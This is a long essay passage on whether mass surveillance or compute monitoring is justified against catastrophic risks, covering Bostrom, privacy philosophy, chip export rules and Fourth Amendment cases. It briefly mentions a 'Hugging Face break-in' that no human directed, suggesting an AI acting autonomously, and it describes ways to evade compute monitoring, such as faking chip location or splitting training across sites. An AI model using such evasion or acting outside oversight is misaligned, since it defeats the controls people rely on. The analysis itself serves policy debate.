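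The plotters whom the software misses may be a bigger problem. If each of them can destroy one city, catching 99% of the 8,000 still leaves 80 ruined cities. If any one of them can destroy the world, catching 99% is not enough. For a 90% chance of catching all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 76,000. The usual way to miss fewer guilty people is to treat weaker evidence as suspicious, which produces more false alarms. Surveillance would therefore have to accuse the most innocent people in the scenario where it seems most necessary.

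### Abuse, entrenchment and radicalisation

Many critics accept that a lone destroyer would be terrible but expect surveillance of everyone to be worse. Bostrom himself describes several of their worries. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority find anyone who lives differently. It could also have a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech or conduct for fear of being watched or punished. In a note, he considers rulers willing to kill much of their own population. At present this would usually cause a revolt and wreck the economy. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles, though he thinks such rulers would often also have less to gain from the killing.

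Waiting until the danger is clear is also risky, because a reliable system would take many years to build and a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." He accepts that this is risky even if nobody intends to activate the system. Officials might respect the rules for years, and then someone less scrupulous could take over a system that is very hard to dismantle.

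The chance that the surveillance system would fall into the wrong hands is unknown, but it accumulates over time. At 1% a year, it would reach about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Keeping it below 10% for a century would require a yearly chance of no more than about 1 in 950. The system might have to run even longer, since some black balls could leave the world vulnerable permanently.

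Bostrom replies in part that a well-meant project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. He also proposes "structured transparency", in which the system operates only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He concedes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire other countries to build their own without the safeguards.

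Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial". He imagines a system that guarantees liberties at least as good as those people enjoy today while detecting and suppressing catastrophic risks. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He calls Bostrom's proposal extreme and finds it not at all clear that any benefit would outweigh the harm.

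Nielsen offers no design, but he is optimistic because past systems were poor. Most had little outside oversight and put the regime's interests before the public's, so obvious improvements remain untried. He is also surprised by how little harm companies like Apple seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen. This is some evidence that watchers can behave well. But Apple's customers can leave and Apple can't arrest them, and neither would be true of a universal surveillance system.

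Although libertarians are familiar with the fear of tyranny, one of them, Huemer (2020), has come some way towards Bostrom's position. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he calls the danger from individuals an important argument against liberty that is hard to answer. He expects technology to keep becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and nearly every technology that can do great good can also do great harm. The logical endpoint is that one person can cheaply destroy everything. He writes that somebody would do it the next day, given that there are 8 billion people in the world.

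Huemer's first option is tight control of the most dangerous technologies, but nobody may be able to foresee which ones those are. His second is defences, but destroying things generally takes fewer resources than protecting them. His third is to monitor everyone closely at all times, especially government officials. He leaves the fourth blank and asks his readers to fill it in. Despite the title, which he admits he chose to attract clicks, he sees no interesting case for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. He concludes that there is a serious argument for "a pretty intrusive state", and he would plainly like someone to refute it.

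One reader objected that states have historically been the best tool for a small group that wants to ruin a whole people. In the comments, Huemer agreed that governments create existential risks, but thought them far safer owners of a world-destroying technology than 8 billion individuals, because any large group will contain plenty of people who want to live. That is probably right about large groups, but governments do not always decide as groups. Huemer himself complains in the essay that a US president can legally order a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason.

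Surveillance might also create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after a Chinese astrophysics student in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, creeping surveillance would produce more would-be destroyers, which would then seem to justify more surveillance.

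A novel is not much evidence, and the student's main ally in the book is an American billionaire radicalised by environmentalism. Bostrom's reasoning about motives also implies that if halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more. The effect could be larger once surveillance is in place, though, because more plotters should mean more who escape detection. In the earlier example, where any one plotter can destroy the world, a system with a 10% chance of missing at least one would have a 19% chance if there were twice as many.

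Ćirković doesn't think this rules surveillance out. He says that Hobson and Corry misunderstood Bostrom when they criticised him in 2023, because the measures Bostrom discusses become more intrusive only as the threat grows. If humanity is unlucky enough, something like the Panopticon could be necessary. He would first have researchers map the space of possible technologies, so that they can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would make narrower restrictions possible, but it would also help anyone who wanted to find a black ball.

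### Treating everyone as a suspect

The second kind of criticism would apply even if nobody ever abused the system. An anonymous reader makes it briefly in a comment on Huemer's essay, writing that the best case for a free society is deontological, meaning that it rests on duties and rights rather than results. But the same reader expects the long-term consequences to far outweigh any such constraint, which a believer in side constraints would dispute.

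Bostrom describes the freedom tag as a successor to the ankle tags that some countries use as an alternative to prison. An offender wears an ankle tag because of something he has done, but a schoolteacher would wear the freedom tag because one person in a million is dangerous and the state has not ruled her out. The state would never finish ruling her out, because she would have to show every day that she is not making a bomb. The objection is that the state should need a reason specific to her before it treats her as a possible mass murderer. This is narrower than the claim that she has a moral right to privacy.

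A defender could reply that airports search everyone and hardly any passengers feel accused. Searching everyone may even be more respectful than picking people out, because nobody has to wonder why they were chosen. But an airport search takes a few minutes and looks only for weapons, and a passenger who objects can take the train. The freedom tag looks for anything suspicious, and its wearer can take it off only where something else is watching her. The airport comparison therefore supports brief checks at dangerous places much better than it supports constant surveillance by a wearable camera.

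In practice, suspicion would also fall unequally. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would mostly flag people who are merely unusual. In a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make, a man who collects old batteries and makes stained glass would be questioned often by freedom officers. Tagging only people of heightened concern would spare everyone else but place the whole burden on those tagged. If software with a 0.1% error rate screened 8 billion people to choose them, the list would include 8 million innocent people.

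On the threshold view, high enough stakes could still override these objections. Bostrom thinks that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept a lot more of it if it were truly necessary to stop the destruction of whole regions. That seems right, but "truly necessary" is a hard condition to meet. Even if it were met, the tag would still infringe the schoolteacher's rights, though it might not violate them.

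Jailing the innocent is much harder to justify. If each plotter would have killed a million people, jailing him along with a hundred innocent people would save 10,000 lives for each innocent prisoner. Some supporters of a threshold would accept that, though they would presumably also think the state owed the prisoners comfortable conditions, generous compensation and release as soon as possible. Nozick would say the state was using them, unless he counted the loss of a city as a catastrophic moral horror. Even a committed defender of expected value should prefer keeping suspects away from the dangerous materials if that would work as well as prison.

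### How much of the argument applies to AI

The case for watching everyone depends on the threat of individuals who could cause mass destruction alone, and Bostrom mostly treats AI as a different kind of danger. He lists it with biological weapons and drone swarms as something that could give states a strong incentive to act disastrously. In a note, he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. He says it is less clear how domestic surveillance could help with dangers like these. It might make a treaty easier to verify, but it could also make war more likely or more destructive, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that controlled their own people very effectively.

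Few organisations can train the most advanced AI systems, and a government can find them by the chips they use without making anyone wear a camera. Wearable cameras, or "freedom tags", would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in, because no human directed it.

The motives are different too. Someone who trains a dangerous model probably expects it to be useful and may believe it is safe. There could be many more such people than would-be destroyers of civilisation, and software designed to detect malice would miss them. Bostrom also limits his argument to activities that a very large majority strongly opposes. When polled, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, which is well short of such a majority, and people who think so do not necessarily want to forbid it.

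The argument fits AI better when AI gives destructive power to a great many people. A model might guide an amateur through making a deadly germ, for example, although a government could first try restricting the laboratory equipment and materials the amateur would need. A harder case would be a dangerous open-weight model that ran on ordinary computers, or a training method so efficient that people could build such a model at home. Governments would then have no short list of data centres to inspect. The Panopticon would reach these people even if they used encryption, because it could see their typing and their screens. But it would also have to distinguish forbidden AI work from ordinary programming, which is difficult because both look like someone typing.

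Methods for building safe superintelligence help only if the people who build it use them, so Nielsen proposes working instead on beneficial surveillance, which could stop those who don't. But software would have to do most of the watching. The Panopticon would give an AI system a live view of nearly every room on Earth and influence over where the police go, so anyone who fears losing control of AI has a particular reason not to build it.

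## Whether there is a moral right not to be watched

A schoolteacher who has to wear a freedom tag can complain that the state suspects her for no reason, or that officials may one day misuse the footage. To object to the watching itself, she needs a moral right not to be watched. According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, the vast majority of philosophers and legal theorists who have considered the matter think there is a moral right to privacy, though they disagree about what it is. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that this right exists and argue that the threat of nuclear and biological weapons can justify much more state surveillance.

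### The argument that nobody has such a right

In *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) define the right narrowly, as a right that outsiders not acquire information that we reserve for ourselves and a few chosen others. They distinguish acquiring information from the means of getting it and from the uses people make of it. A burglar who reads a woman's diary infringes her property rights by breaking in, and he wrongs her again if he blackmails her. Persson and Savulescu dispute that he also wrongs her just by learning what the diary says.

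Persson and Savulescu argue that there can be rights against certain ways of acquiring information and certain uses of it, but not against acquiring it, because coming to know something is not an action. On their view, rights hold against actions, which people can control, whereas someone who acquires information is caused to be in an internal state. A person with open eyes can't help seeing what is in front of him, but a duty could require him to shut his eyes, since that is an action. They offer the comparison of a frightened person, who may have a duty not to run away and leave others in trouble but can't have a duty to stop his throat from going dry.

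They also imagine beings who can see through walls or read a mind at a glance. These beings would learn everything about us without affecting our bodies or homes any more than an ordinary look does, so our rights over our bodies and property would give us no grounds to complain about them.

If the argument works, a government has to justify only how it carries out surveillance and how it uses the results. Persson and Savulescu accept that the state may have good reason to grant legal rights to privacy, but those rights could rest on the common good, and if so, they should presumably give way when the common good requires more surveillance. A government facing a threat of mass destruction would not have to show that the threat was great enough to override a moral right to privacy, but it would still have to respect other rights. Persson and Savulescu assume that people have rights over their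 own bodies, so they would need a separate justification for forcing a tag around the schoolteacher's neck, while a camera across the street would be much easier for them to defend.

The weak step in Persson and Savulescu's argument is from "knowing is not an action" to "no right can concern it". Being drunk is not an action either. It is an internal state that alcohol causes and nobody can end at will, yet a surgeon on call has a duty not to get drunk. Persson and Savulescu could reply that her duty concerns drinking, which is a means to that state, and that drinking is wrong only because she might then harm a patient. But that reply shifts the question to whether it is bad for people to be known against their will, even if nothing further happens to them. The distinction between actions and states can't settle that question. Persson and Savulescu think that acquiring information is morally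 neutral in itself, and their critics disagree.

### Gawkers, stalkers and God

In a 2019 article in *Neuroethics*, Jan Christoph Bublitz offered two counterexamples: a stalker who systematically follows somebody around, and a passer-by who gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. Bublitz also argued that anyone who accepts property rights should accept rights to the person, and that these must include mental privacy.

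In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu answer that the gawker acts wrongly because he exploits a situation that he could have created only by violating her rights. They compare him to someone who spends money that a stranger has transferred to his account by mistake, which is wrong although it violates no right. On the stalker, they argue that nobody has a moral right not to be followed for a few seconds, and ask "how could the mere passage of time bring a moral right into existence?" They think the state may still ban prolonged following, just as it may restrict weapons, because of what people might go on to do. They also think that rights over one's mind don't help Bublitz, because only invasive ways of learning about a person's mind would infringe those rights.

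Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, considers a case in which a gust of wind blows away a woman's clothes. A man who happens to see her has not violated her right to privacy. If he keeps looking when she obviously minds, he learns more about her, so he can violate the right even as Persson and Savulescu define it. Lundgren adds that staring can also harm her by making her feel like an object, even if she has no fear of what he will do next. By going outdoors, she implicitly agreed to be seen but not to be stared at.

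Persson and Savulescu reply that it makes no difference how much the man learns, but they accept that continuing to look is an action and "may well violate a right". This is a large concession, because the man has not touched her or taken anything of hers. The right therefore seems to be a right not to be looked at in certain ways, which most people would call a right to privacy. Persson and Savulescu can't easily appeal to her humiliation instead, because they have followed Thomson in denying that distress shows a violation of rights when it depends on the sufferer's beliefs. It is also not so odd that time should matter. A neighbour who plays one bar on the trumpet at three in the morning has probably not infringed anyone's rights, but he may have done so if he is still playing at six.

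Stalking is a less decisive example. In *Violations of Privacy and Law*, Guelke and Sorell use the value of privacy to explain why stalking is harmful, and they note that victims often become obsessed with the stalker and what he will do next. But fear of what he will do next also fits Persson and Savulescu's view that the danger lies in how he might use what he learns.

Persson and Savulescu are most confident in a thought experiment about God. An all-knowing and morally perfect being would know everything about everyone and do no wrong, so they conclude that nobody can have a right not to be known. Their premise is disputable, since *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* (1984) argues that such a God would violate a human right without justification. *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (Lundgren 2025) objects that the argument needs God to be at least possible, and that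 the right might hold only between human beings. Lundgren adds that if God could choose not to know but knows anyway, this shows at most that the right can be overridden. This last point seems correct, and a state that overrides a right still has to justify doing so.

Another reply to Persson and Savulescu accepts that merely knowing something violates no right. Thomson accepted this, but held that looking and listening can violate rights. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch develops a similar idea, that every violation of the right to privacy involves inquiry, which means taking steps towards answering a question. In one of Munch's examples, a man hides a camera in somebody's house and never watches the footage. He has learned nothing, but he may already have violated the householder's right, because he has gathered evidence. Someone who buys an X-ray device to spy on a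 neighbour but never uses it has not violated the neighbour's right. Persson and Savulescu would classify inquiry as a means of acquiring information, but there could still be a right against it.

### A sensor that touches no one

Suppose a sensor in a public street picks up sound and heat that already escape from a laboratory employee's flat. It takes nothing, touches no one and never leaks data. An officer uses it to monitor her at home in the evenings, tells nobody and never acts on what he learns. On Persson and Savulescu's account, she has little to complain about, unless they treat his listening as another action that violates a right. Most people in her position would object even before they knew what he planned to do.

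Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, would side with her. He imagines perfectly virtuous agents who read people's mail and can't pass on what they learn, and he thinks the people are harmed anyway. He admits that this is an intuition he can say little to support, except that people often feel exposed or humiliated in such cases, and fear of misuse doesn't seem to explain all of that feeling.

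Königs thinks it would be irrational to object to "perfectly benign" surveillance, a hypothetical case in which a state collects vast amounts of data with no risk, now or later, that anyone will look at it illicitly or use it for a bad purpose. He reasons that people would get more security with no obvious downside. The idea still makes him uneasy, but he puts this down to his experience of real surveillance systems, none of which is so safe.

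Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, criticizes philosophers for relying too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions when they define the right to privacy. Königs trusts his intuition about the virtuous agents and explains away his unease about the machine. A critic could do the reverse, and Königs acknowledges that his argument is open to this challenge. Basing a national surveillance policy on either intuition alone would be rash.

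### When only a machine is watching

Governments already use surveillance that is almost entirely automated. During the Covid pandemic, as Königs recounts, Taiwan's authorities tracked the phones of people in quarantine with a "digital fence", which notified officials when somebody left their designated site. A comparable system for reducing AI risk might scan a laboratory employee's private messages, delete them at once, and alert a human only if it found a match, such as an apparent offer to sell model weights. Whether this would infringe the employee's right to privacy depends on what that right protects.

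One popular answer is control over information. On Beate Rössler's version, something is private if a person can control access to it herself. This means the scanner infringes the employee's right as soon as it reads a message without her permission, even if it never finds a match. Critics of this account, such as Kevin Macnish, use the example of a woman who leaves her diary in a coffee shop. A stranger keeps it for half an hour without opening it and hands it back. She lost control of the diary, but she doesn't seem to have lost any privacy. Königs accepts that this could be called a loss of "control privacy", but he thinks that in surveillance such control matters only because someone might look at the data or misuse it. If he is right, the control account implies that the scanner infringes the employee's right but doesn't easily explain why the infringement is serious.

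Macnish prefers the access account, on which privacy is lost only when somebody accesses the information. He and Königs don't count software as somebody, because it lacks "semantic understanding". So the employee keeps her privacy until the software finds a match and a human reads her message. The error rate therefore matters morally, because every false alarm leads an official to read an innocent person's messages. As with the freedom tag, a daily error rate of 0.1% would falsely flag about three in ten innocent people within a year.

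That software understands nothing is less obvious than it was in 2022, since a language model can now summarise a conversation and answer questions about it. One could also argue that a scanner is part of the agency that uses it, much as binoculars are part of how a guard sees. Some philosophers who accept the access account of privacy think the right to privacy covers more than actual access. Munch cites Lundgren's proposal that the right forbids putting someone's privacy at substantial risk, and Carissa Véliz's view that a person can infringe it by securing a position from which to invade someone's privacy, intending to do so. An agency that stores every message for possible later reading would probably infringe the right on both views. Its case would be stronger if it deleted the messages at once. Even then, Munch's own account gives a reason to object, because the agency is gathering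 evidence about the person whose messages it scans, although he doesn't claim that every inquiry violates a right.

In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards defends a more specific kind of privacy, which he calls intellectual privacy. It is the freedom to read, think and talk through ideas in private before deciding what to say in public. People who believe they are being watched may stick to safe ideas, whether the watcher is a person or a program. Unlike an alarm on a laboratory door, the scanner therefore infringes the employee's intellectual privacy if it covers what she reads and what she writes to friends, because she can't know which half-formed thought will produce a match.

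Some evidence supports this chilling effect. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by about 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, though other things may have contributed. In a 2016 survey by Elizabeth Stoycheff, telling Facebook users about government surveillance made them less willing to express opinions they thought unpopular only if they also believed the surveillance was justified. If that result holds more widely, monitoring for AI safety could have its strongest chilling effect on people who agree with its purpose.

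In the republican tradition of political thought, the wrong of being watched lies in the power that the watcher has over the watched. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) sets out Philip Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. On this account, it matters who can change the list of things the scanner looks for. If officials can add criticism of the minister to the list and nobody can stop them, they dominate the employee even if the scanner never sends an alert. They may not dominate her at all if the list is public, changes need a court's approval, and she can challenge an alert.

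Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can reduce domination because they have no will of their own and leave less to the discretion of tired or prejudiced officials. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must keep equal influence over the people in charge. A republican could also accept Königs's benign state if its officials were unable to abuse the system, but not if only their decency kept them from doing so, because they would then be in the position of the kindly master.

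Persson and Savulescu's argument doesn't apply to this complaint, because the complaint isn't about anyone acquiring information. Their comparison with weapons even supports the complaint. If the state may restrict guns because of what their owners might do, citizens have a similar reason to restrict the state's surveillance.

The access account leaves the most room for narrow monitoring. It would even permit broad monitoring, such as an accurate scanner that reads everybody's messages, so long as humans saw almost none of them. Intellectual privacy leaves room for software that watches for model weights leaving the laboratory, but little for software that reads private conversations. The republican account could allow either, if the people being monitored had real power to contest it. Under the control account, monitoring an employee's personal information without her consent infringes her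 right, and only a great enough danger could justify it.

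## Monitoring chips, data centres and cloud customers

Most proposals for monitoring compute are aimed at machines, which have no privacy of their own. Under the mildest, a government would learn only that a company owns a large data centre. Under others, an inspector could rerun a customer's program to see what it does, or monitoring would extend to computers in people's homes. The rights objection is weak against the mildest measures and much stronger against monitoring home computers, so it matters how intrusive monitoring would have to be to work.

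Compute is easier to control than the other things AI depends on. Chips are hard to hide in large numbers, and a government can stop people from buying them, whereas it can't easily stop anyone from using a published idea. Chips also perform a countable number of operations, so the size of a training run roughly indicates how capable the model will be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites these properties as the usual case for regulating compute. Control is also easier because only dozens of factories make the most advanced chips, according to Barnett and colleagues.

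The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, equivalent to a data centre running 10,000 chips for a month.

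### What each measure reveals

At a minimum, a government can require the owners of large data centres to report them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required this for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. The government would have learned which companies owned very large computers and almost nothing about anyone else. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody had tested whether companies with a reason to lie would report accurately. Electricity meters offer a partial check, but they can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation.

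Know-your-customer rules reveal more, because many organisations train models on chips they rent. The cloud provider would find out who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it says the computing is for. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings to trigger at fractions of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid this by splitting the work among several providers. To stop that, somebody would have to pool the providers' records, which would create a central register of who rents computing power and how much.

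A chip location check can intrude less than a customer check. The chip uses a secret cryptographic key to sign replies to servers whose positions are known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the replies, but to make it seem nearer, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in another device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as the main security problem. They note that the check might reveal only the chip's general location. That reveals nothing about any particular person if the chip is in a data centre, but if it is in a laptop, it would show roughly where the owner lives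 and when they travel.

Classification software would infer what chips are doing from outward signs such as power use, network traffic and processor load. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. The provider would learn that a customer was training a model, but not what the model was for. If a provider ran 100,000 non-training jobs a month and the software mislabelled 5% of them as training, the provider would have 5,000 jobs to ask about that involved no training. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from signs like power use to be difficult against a determined state, but perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. That access would sacrifice much of the privacy that made the method attractive.

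Partial re-running requires access to the code from the start. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and a verifier repeats a sample of the jobs in a secure facility that both sides trust. If 5% of the entries are false, repeating 60 entries chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 a month would take nearly ten months to add up to a run of 10²⁵ operations.

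The verifier needs the customer's program and data to repeat a job. If the customer is a hospital training a model on patient records, the verifier will handle information about thousands of people who are not cloud customers themselves.

Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of consumer hardware and possible compulsory monitoring of some of it. Monitoring might become necessary if advanced models had already spread widely or if dangerous AI work came to need very little compute. The authorities would then be checking what private individuals do on their own machines, and nearly all of those people would have nothing to do with advanced AI.

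### Where the American rules stand

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, and Commerce had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order a year later.

Export controls have since introduced customer checks. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), made sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China conditional on the Chinese purchaser screening its customers. The screening extends to anyone who uses the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). As a side effect, customers in China may have to identify themselves to a company whose records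 their government can probably demand.

A broader rule followed in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips had apparently been free to rent them in places like Malaysia and Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power. In 2025, BIS began to treat training models for Chinese-headquartered companies as a warning sign, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

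Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export controls. The rule also covers companies based in Russia, Iran and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

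Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS also expects them to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including checks on each customer's direct and indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide the information. A data centre can hardly show that it has no restricted customers without investigating the unrestricted ones too. For example, a start-up in Singapore might face extra questions because one of its main shareholders lives in Shanghai.

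The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to do this. BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) openly mocks that claim. The rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

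Congress has concentrated on where chips go. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, and in early December congressional leaders cleared it to be included in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the same week as the leaders' decision, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside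 the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits.

The sponsors' main purpose is to keep chips away from China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* quotes them on smuggling and American leadership, not extinction. Anyone who supports these measures as a way to reduce catastrophic AI risk would need to show separately that they do. The records Commerce collects to enforce a trade rule could also help reduce that risk, but they could be used for other purposes that nobody has yet defended.

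### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place.

For decades the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to information held by a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the telephone numbers a person dials. The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police carry out a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records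 from the network. It reasoned that these records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them because it is hard to live without a phone.

The Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from a bank robbery in Virginia. Police had a warrant requiring Google to produce anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery, which gave them 19 devices. They then obtained wider movements for nine of these and names for three, including Okello Chatrie's. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. She reasoned that a short extract is no less worrying when officials can choose it with hindsight from a record of everywhere a person has been.

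The Court did not decide whether the warrant was good enough. Justice Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, called the decision an "irresponsible escapade" that would not affect the outcome for Chatrie (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but wanted to ask whether the records were, in the Amendment's words, Chatrie's "papers" or "effects". He also wondered how Google's records differed from the bank's in *Miller*.

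Cloud customers' names, payments and chip-hours look much like the bank records in *Miller*, which the Court has not overruled, so a demand for them would probably not count as a search of the customers. Kagan compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Customers' code and training data seem closer to those, so a government that copied a customer's program to re-run it would probably be carrying out a search. A warrant for that would be hard to get, because random sampling picks jobs that nobody has any particular reason to suspect.

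*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests another route. Los Angeles made hotels record details of their guests and show the register to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had considered the objection, but it did not question the duty to keep the register. So Congress could probably make cloud companies keep customer registers, if the companies could challenge a demand for the records before complying. The Court allows weaker protection against searches in a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing. It declined to add hotels partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A government would presumably argue that training the most advanced AI models does pose such a risk.

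The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, so guests had to rely on the hotels to assert it. Cloud customers might be in the same position. In *Chatrie*, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out, the police first asked for wider location data and user identities for all 19 devices, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. A cloud company that needs the government's permission to obtain chips may be less willing to resist such requests.

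The Supreme Court also left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies. That exception would cover a search of a data centre while a dangerous system was escaping from it, but not permanent monitoring against a danger that may be years away. Many foreign customers affected by the November rule could not rely on the Fourth Amendment, because the Court held in 1990 that it does not cover searches of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad.

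### A few dozen buildings

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that monitoring a few dozen very large data centres affects hardly any natural persons. A company has trade secrets, but it can't feel exposed or humiliated when an inspector counts its processors. The schoolteacher who would have had to wear a freedom tag under universal surveillance wouldn't notice these inspections. This reply seems right about reporting and location checks, and it makes them much easier to justify than surveillance of everyone.

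Customer checks are harder to defend in this way. Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, who support governing compute, warned in a 2024 article that it could also threaten civil liberties. For example, a group of exiles might rent chips to search through millions of leaked documents from the government they fled. They would pose no danger to anyone, but they would have good reason not to give their names and purpose to a provider that does business with that government. Requiring them to register could harm them even if the register worked exactly as its designers intended.

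The number of data centres to monitor may not stay small either. Scher and Thiergart observe that large training runs tend to take place in a few big data centres when nobody restricts them, but that anyone breaking a ban would want to hide and could spread the training over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips or fewer. They conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centres may be necessary. The ban would therefore increase the number of sites that inspectors have to watch, and most of the additional operators would have done nothing wrong.

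Better algorithms could make the problem much worse. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 750 H100s running for a year, and the compute needed halves every eight months. Training it in a year would take 94 chips after two years, 12 after four, and one or two after six. These figures ignore improvements in chips, which would reduce the number needed even faster. The halving time is an assumption, but any steady fall would eventually have the same effect.

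Regulators would have trouble keeping a compute threshold at the right level. Ansari reports that the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit covers more developers each year, and some researchers want to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶ operations. That would spare ordinary developers but may let dangerous models through, because a model of a given danger takes less compute to train as algorithms improve. A limit meant to catch such models should therefore come down over time, which would bring in universities, then small companies, and eventually people with good gaming computers.

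Inspectors would also have to look more closely at the places they already watch. In the earlier example, a data centre accounted for 90% of its chip-hours, and a forbidden run using all the rest would have taken nearly ten months. If the same model needed an eighth as much compute, the run would take about five weeks. The data centre would then have to account for almost 99% of its chip-hours to provide the same assurance.

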